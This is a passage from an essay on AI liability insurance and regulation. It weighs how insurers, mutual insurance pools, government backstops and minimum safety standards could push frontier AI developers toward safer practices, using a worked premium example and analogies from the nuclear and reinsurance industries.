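If a developer had to buy liability insurance, its insurer would have a financial reason to make it careful. According to Trout, an insurer can charge less for safer practices, inspect the customer, refuse cover to anyone without certain safeguards, or refuse a claim when the customer has broken the terms. Insurers have pushed for safety before, as when fire insurers promoted brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and car insurers later paid for crash tests and lobbied for airbags.

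Nuclear power is Trout's best example, because early insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. By the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. That was roughly right, while the latest government report put the figure at once in 20,000 years. Insurers with their own money at stake can apparently estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe reasonably well, at least for a technology that changes slowly.

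Insurance also creates moral hazard, but Trout argues that frontier developers already take too little care, so an insurer's demands could improve matters overall. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout quotes, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage developers to reduce the risks. An insurer may also find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent harm. After some cyber attacks, insurers' lawyers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

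For now, most insurers are trying to avoid the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers applied that year to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. OpenAI could reportedly buy only about $300 million of coverage, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. An insurer that covers a few hundred million dollars of a possible multi-trillion-dollar loss has little reason to spend heavily on preventing it.

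Suppose the market did develop and insurers offered a developer $1 billion of cover. A safeguard would cost the developer $15 million a year and reduce the chance of a full claim from 5% to 3%. Insurers need $5 million for their expenses. The table shows the developer's yearly costs in millions of dollars.

| | With the safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate premium | 35 | 55 |
| Cost of the safeguard | 15 | 0 |
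| Total | 50 | 55 |
| Premium after a 30% price cut | 24.5 | 38.5 |
| Total after the price cut | 39.5 | 38.5 |

When premiums are adequate, the developer saves $5 million by adopting the safeguard. In a soft market where all premiums are 30% lower, it saves $1 million by not adopting it. The discount for being safe has shrunk from $20 million to $14 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, even though no insurer has relaxed a rule or misjudged the developer.

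An insurer could refuse to sell cover without the safeguard, but a rival that didn't insist on it would then win the customer. Competition doesn't inevitably erode such requirements, since cyber insurers seem to have kept most of their security requirements as prices fell. But those were mostly ordinary precautions that customers wanted anyway. An AI developer would resist much harder if its insurer asked it to delay a major release by two months. Insurers would also have only a handful of developers to sell to, so losing one would mean losing a large share of the market.

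Making insurance compulsory wouldn't solve this problem. Harrington points out that people with few assets tend to choose cheap, poor-quality cover when the law requires them to buy insurance. A developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe would look for the cheapest insurer that asked the fewest questions, and regulators would have to make sure the insurer could pay.

Trout proposes to avoid price competition by having developers form and jointly own a single mutual insurer that covers only catastrophes. The law could require developers to have this cover and forbid each of them from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. With no rival to undercut it, the mutual could keep its demands on developers in place through a soft market. The nuclear industry has both a mutual and a joint insurance pool, and Trout believes they helped reduce serious incidents by more than a factor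 of ten.

A mutual would still answer to its members. Trout argues that no single developer would control the board, but all of them might agree that a costly safeguard was unnecessary. Mutuals showed restraint in one American soft market but no more than other insurers in another, so shared ownership doesn't guarantee restraint. A mutual also couldn't pay for the worst disasters. If five developers each contributed $1 billion a year and nothing went wrong for a decade, it would have about $50 billion, or 1% of a $5 trillion loss. A mutual would be more useful as an inspector that every developer had to satisfy.

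CSIS suggests that the government should eventually cover catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't, as it does in part for nuclear accidents. That would help victims, but like a guaranty fund, it could reward risk. Congress could limit this danger by recovering the money afterwards from all frontier developers, in proportion to their revenue. Each would then have a reason to report a careless rival. CSIS also wants a national database of AI incidents, and licensed organisations to check companies' safety claims. Both would be worth having even if insurers never covered a catastrophe, since regulators need this information too.

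### The case against strict minimum standards

Strict standards take money and time. Lawmakers could require many burdensome measures like OpenAI's constant monitoring of training without knowing which were worthwhile. Delay also harms people if the model would have helped to find a new drug or fix a dangerous software flaw. People tend to blame a regulator much more for an accident it failed to prevent than for benefits that arrived late, so it may demand too much.

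Minimum standards may also protect the companies that are already ahead. A fixed cost of $20 million a year would be 20% of revenue for a developer earning $100 million, but only about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned that even the voluntary federal review could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies and gives future governments too much leverage. *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market think tank CEI, raises a similar concern about officials choosing "trusted partners".

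This objection is a good reason to design standards carefully, but a weak reason to have none. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The drawback is that a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's. Insurance also suggests that minimum standards needn't keep new companies out of a market. American insurers have long needed a licence and a minimum amount of capital, yet Harrington saw no substantial barriers to entry in most of their markets.

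Foreign competition is the harder problem. If American rules delay American developers by three months, a Chinese developer that was six months behind will be only three months behind. Customers might switch to its models, which may have had less testing. A country that fears this will be tempted to relax its standards whenever a foreign rival gets close.

Insurance regulators have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. They can't supervise every foreign reinsurer, but they can decide whether American insurers may use a foreign company's reinsurance to reduce their reported liabilities. After the failures of the 1980s, when some reinsurers turned out to be insolvent and many others refused to pay, the NAIC tightened the conditions for this, and foreign reinsurers that wanted the business had to meet them.

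Governments could treat foreign AI models the same way by requiring any model sold to their citizens or used by public bodies to pass the same tests. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell there. Such a requirement would stop a careless foreign developer from winning those customers with an untested product. It wouldn't stop people from downloading a model released for free, and it wouldn't apply to another government building one for its own use. To address those cases, countries would have to agree on limits and find a way to check that the others were keeping to them.
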